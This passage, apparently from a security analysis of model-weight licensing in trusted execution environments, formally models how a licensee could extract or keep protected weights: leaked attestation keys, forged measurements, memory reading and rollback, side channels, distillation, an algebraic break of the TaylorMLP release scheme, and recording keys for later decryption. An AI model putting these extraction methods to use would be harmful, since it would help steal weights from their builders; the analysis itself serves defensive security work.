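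A can copy a leaked key to any computer or sell it, but the manufacturer can withdraw trust in that key if it learns of the leak. With DDRop, A has to keep the altered machine, and replacing its key wouldn't help because the hardware would sign false reports with the new one too.

In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues also switched another VM into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and then restored the original state. The victim's attestation status didn't change. TDX has a stronger optional mode that prevents this attack, though not the forged measurement. The rule for reading a runtime's memory is:

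```
rule ReadMemory:
  [ Running(a, e, k, W) ]
  --[ Read(a) ]->
  [ Running(a, e, k, W), Out(<e, k, W>) ]
```

With this rule, key secrecy fails but the other four properties still hold. The builder loses control of the weights even though all the evidence it receives is true, because an honest runtime did attest and does later delete its copy.

Both interposers that interfere with memory also weaken the defence against rollback. A key is erased by overwriting it, and a processor that can't detect old data can't guarantee that the new data replaced it. Restoring the memory of a runtime that has already deleted its copy has the same effect as the `Restore` rule for snapshots, so a confirmation of deletion is reliable only if the memory can't be rolled back. This is an extrapolation, because De Meulemeester and colleagues aimed their two TDX case studies at other data.

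| Failure | Key secrecy | Attested release | No late release | True confirmation | No use after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attestation key leaks | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| The hardware signs a false measurement | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| The intruder reads the runtime's memory | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The intruder restores old memory | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

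In all four cases, A can get answers to new queries after a confirmed revocation.

### Flaws in the approved software

Even hardware that works perfectly protects only the software the builder approved. If that software has an export function, A can use it to make a plaintext copy of the weights while all five properties hold. The builder can look for such a function and remove it, but an accidental flaw is harder to find.

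NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind. NEAR AI runs open models inside TEEs and sells access to them. An intruder exploited a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source inference engine on its servers, and was able to run code on one of them. On 8 November, the intruder could have seen requests that the server was processing, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI says that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE.

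The incident also exposed account details of about 100 users and data from 18 agents, but the intruder got these from systems outside the TEE. NEAR AI's models are public, so their weights were not secret, but the same kind of flaw in a licensed runtime would put the weights at risk. Code that can read a request in memory may also be able to read k and W.

The flaw could also affect the runtime's reports. A launch measurement identifies the software that started in the TEE. If an intruder later takes over that software, the measurement stays the same, and the intruder can get the hardware to sign reports from inside the TEE. In the model, the intruder can then use both `ReadMemory` and `ForgedMeasurement` to copy the weights, then send the broker a valid but false confirmation of deletion.

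NEAR AI installed a fix on all its servers and replaced its credentials. A builder can't do this on a machine that A administers, and A may prefer the version with the flaw. The builder therefore has to remove the old measurement from the list of approved software, which in the Weight Custody Manifest means changing the signed policy, and refuse to renew leases for runtimes that still use the old version. With the lease described earlier, A would have up to 25 hours and 5 minutes to exploit the flaw after the builder decides to stop renewing. The example protocol can't represent this, since its only approved measurement is the constant `'ok'`. An analyst would need a set of approved measurements from which the builder can remove entries.

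### Leaks smaller than a term

All the failures so far give the intruder a complete term, such as a key or the weights, but real attacks often reveal information bit by bit. *SKYFALL* presents an attack that samples data left in the caches of AMD processors, including data from protected VMs. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a framework that traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX VM reads, without revealing their contents. AMD again treats the technique as known and out of scope. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

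A symbolic model has no term for "some of W" or "the address the runtime just read". The analyst can split W into many smaller terms and leak a few, but the tool can't calculate how many the intruder needs to have a useful AI model.

Encrypting the weights makes copies of the file harmless as long as the key k stays secret, but k is much smaller than the weights and can leak much faster. A leak of one byte a second would take almost 32,000 years to reveal a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so the same leak would reveal k in 32 seconds, and anyone can download the file that k decrypts.

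An intruder may be able to recover the key k from only part of it, even though k would still be secret in the symbolic model. If the intruder has 224 of the 256 bits, finding the rest takes at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion) attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

### Copying the model's behaviour

A can also imitate the model without attacking the TEE by training another model on the answers it saved during its licence, a technique called distillation.

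An analyst could try to add this to the symbolic model with a function `imitate` and the equation

infer(imitate(W), x) = infer(W, x),

plus a rule that gives imitate(W) to anyone who has saved some answers. The property about new queries would then fail for every protocol that allows A to ask anything at all. Without the equation, the property holds even if A has saved a billion answers. Both results are useless to a builder, who wants to know how good an imitation A can train from a given number of answers.

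At ten queries a second, A would collect about 315 million answers in a year. A limit on queries makes copying harder, but it also restricts the use A has paid for.

### Releasing weights without trusted hardware

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on trusted hardware by publishing the weights in an altered form that people can run but supposedly can't turn back into the original. One such scheme, TaylorMLP, also makes the model up to eight times slower, so that people still have a reason to pay for the original. Its designers gave only informal arguments for its security. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) defined security precisely and then broke the scheme in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*.

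Their definitions are games, which are experiments with an attacker and a clear rule for winning. W′ denotes the released version of W.

- **Weight recovery.** The attacker receives W′ and has to produce weights very close to W.
- **Efficient inference.** The attacker receives W′ and a query x. It has to produce nearly the same answer as the official slow program, at a lower computing cost.
- **Indistinguishability.** The attacker receives two different sets of weights trained on the same data, together with the released version of one of them. It has to decide which one that is.

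For the first two games, the attacker's advantage is its probability of winning. For indistinguishability, where a random guess wins half the time, the advantage is 2·|Pr[win] − ½|. A scheme is secure in a game if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage. Unlike symbolic properties, these definitions can include approximate answers, probabilities and amounts of computation.

Security against weight recovery is the weakest of the three. An attacker who can recover W can compare it with the two candidates and win the indistinguishability game. The attacker can also run W and win the efficient-inference game, if recovering and running W together take less computation than one run of the slow program.

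TaylorMLP fails even the weakest game. It replaces a layer's weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum that approximates a function near a chosen point. For a single weight w, the published coefficients have the form

θₙ = w · f⁽ⁿ⁾(u) ÷ n!, for n = 1, 2, …

where f is a known function, f⁽ⁿ⁾ is its nth derivative and u is an unknown number. Dividing one coefficient by another removes w:

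(p! · θₚ) ÷ (q! · θ_q) = f⁽ᵖ⁾(u) ÷ f⁽�q⁾(u).

The only unknown left is u. Once the attacker has solved for u, any of the coefficients gives w.

Yang and colleagues tried this on six models with up to 13 billion parameters. They recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the altered weights to within 1% of the original values. Recovery for the largest model took less than ten minutes on a machine without a GPU, at an estimated cost of $0.22.

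They conclude that TaylorMLP also fails the efficient-inference game. This is right in practice, because an attacker who recovers the weights once can then answer any number of queries quickly. It is less clear under the game's own definition, which counts only the time to answer one query. Recovering the weights takes ten minutes, which is probably longer than one slow answer takes.

A symbolic tool would have missed the scheme's weakness, which is in the algebra inside the release function, because the symbolic model leaves that algebra out. An analyst would naturally write W′ as release(W), with no rule for recovering W, and the tool would then prove that W stays secret.

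Even a secure scheme of this type wouldn't provide revocation. Anyone who has W′ and the public program can run the slow model indefinitely, even after their licence ends. Yang and colleagues also note that an attacker with enough computing time could distil W′ into a faster model. Their definition of efficient inference excludes this attack by limiting the attacker to less computation than one official run, but a real customer isn't bound by that limit.

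### When the cryptography itself fails

The attacks on memory exploited the way the hardware uses AES, the cipher that protects the memory, and did not break AES itself. Symbolic analysis assumes that nobody will find a mathematical weakness in the encryption and signatures themselves, but that assumption can fail too.

In 2017, researchers from Google and CWI Amsterdam, a Dutch research institute, produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a function that many systems still used. This cannot happen in a symbolic model, where different messages always have different hashes. A large enough quantum computer could recover the private keys used in RSA and other common public-key algorithms. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published three standards designed to resist such attacks, FIPS 203, 204 and 205.

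In the example protocol, what happens if an algorithm is broken would depend on which function failed. If signatures became forgeable, A could imitate the hardware and obtain k, but only while the broker still released keys under an active licence. A builder that learned of the problem in time could stop all releases and change the algorithm.

A weakness in the public-key encryption would be worse, because it would also affect the past:

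1. On the first day of the licence, A records message 3, which contains k encrypted with the runtime's public key.
2. The licence ends. The runtime deletes its copy and sends a genuine confirmation.
3. Years later, somebody finds a way to decrypt such messages without the private key.
4. A decrypts the recording, obtains k and uses it to decrypt the public file.

An analyst can represent step 3 with a rule that turns seal(m, E) into m and records the moment of the break. Key secrecy then holds until that moment and fails afterwards for every licence the builder has granted. Switching to a stronger algorithm after the first release protects only later messages. A builder that wants its weights to stay secret for ten years therefore has to encrypt even the first key with an algorithm that will last that long.
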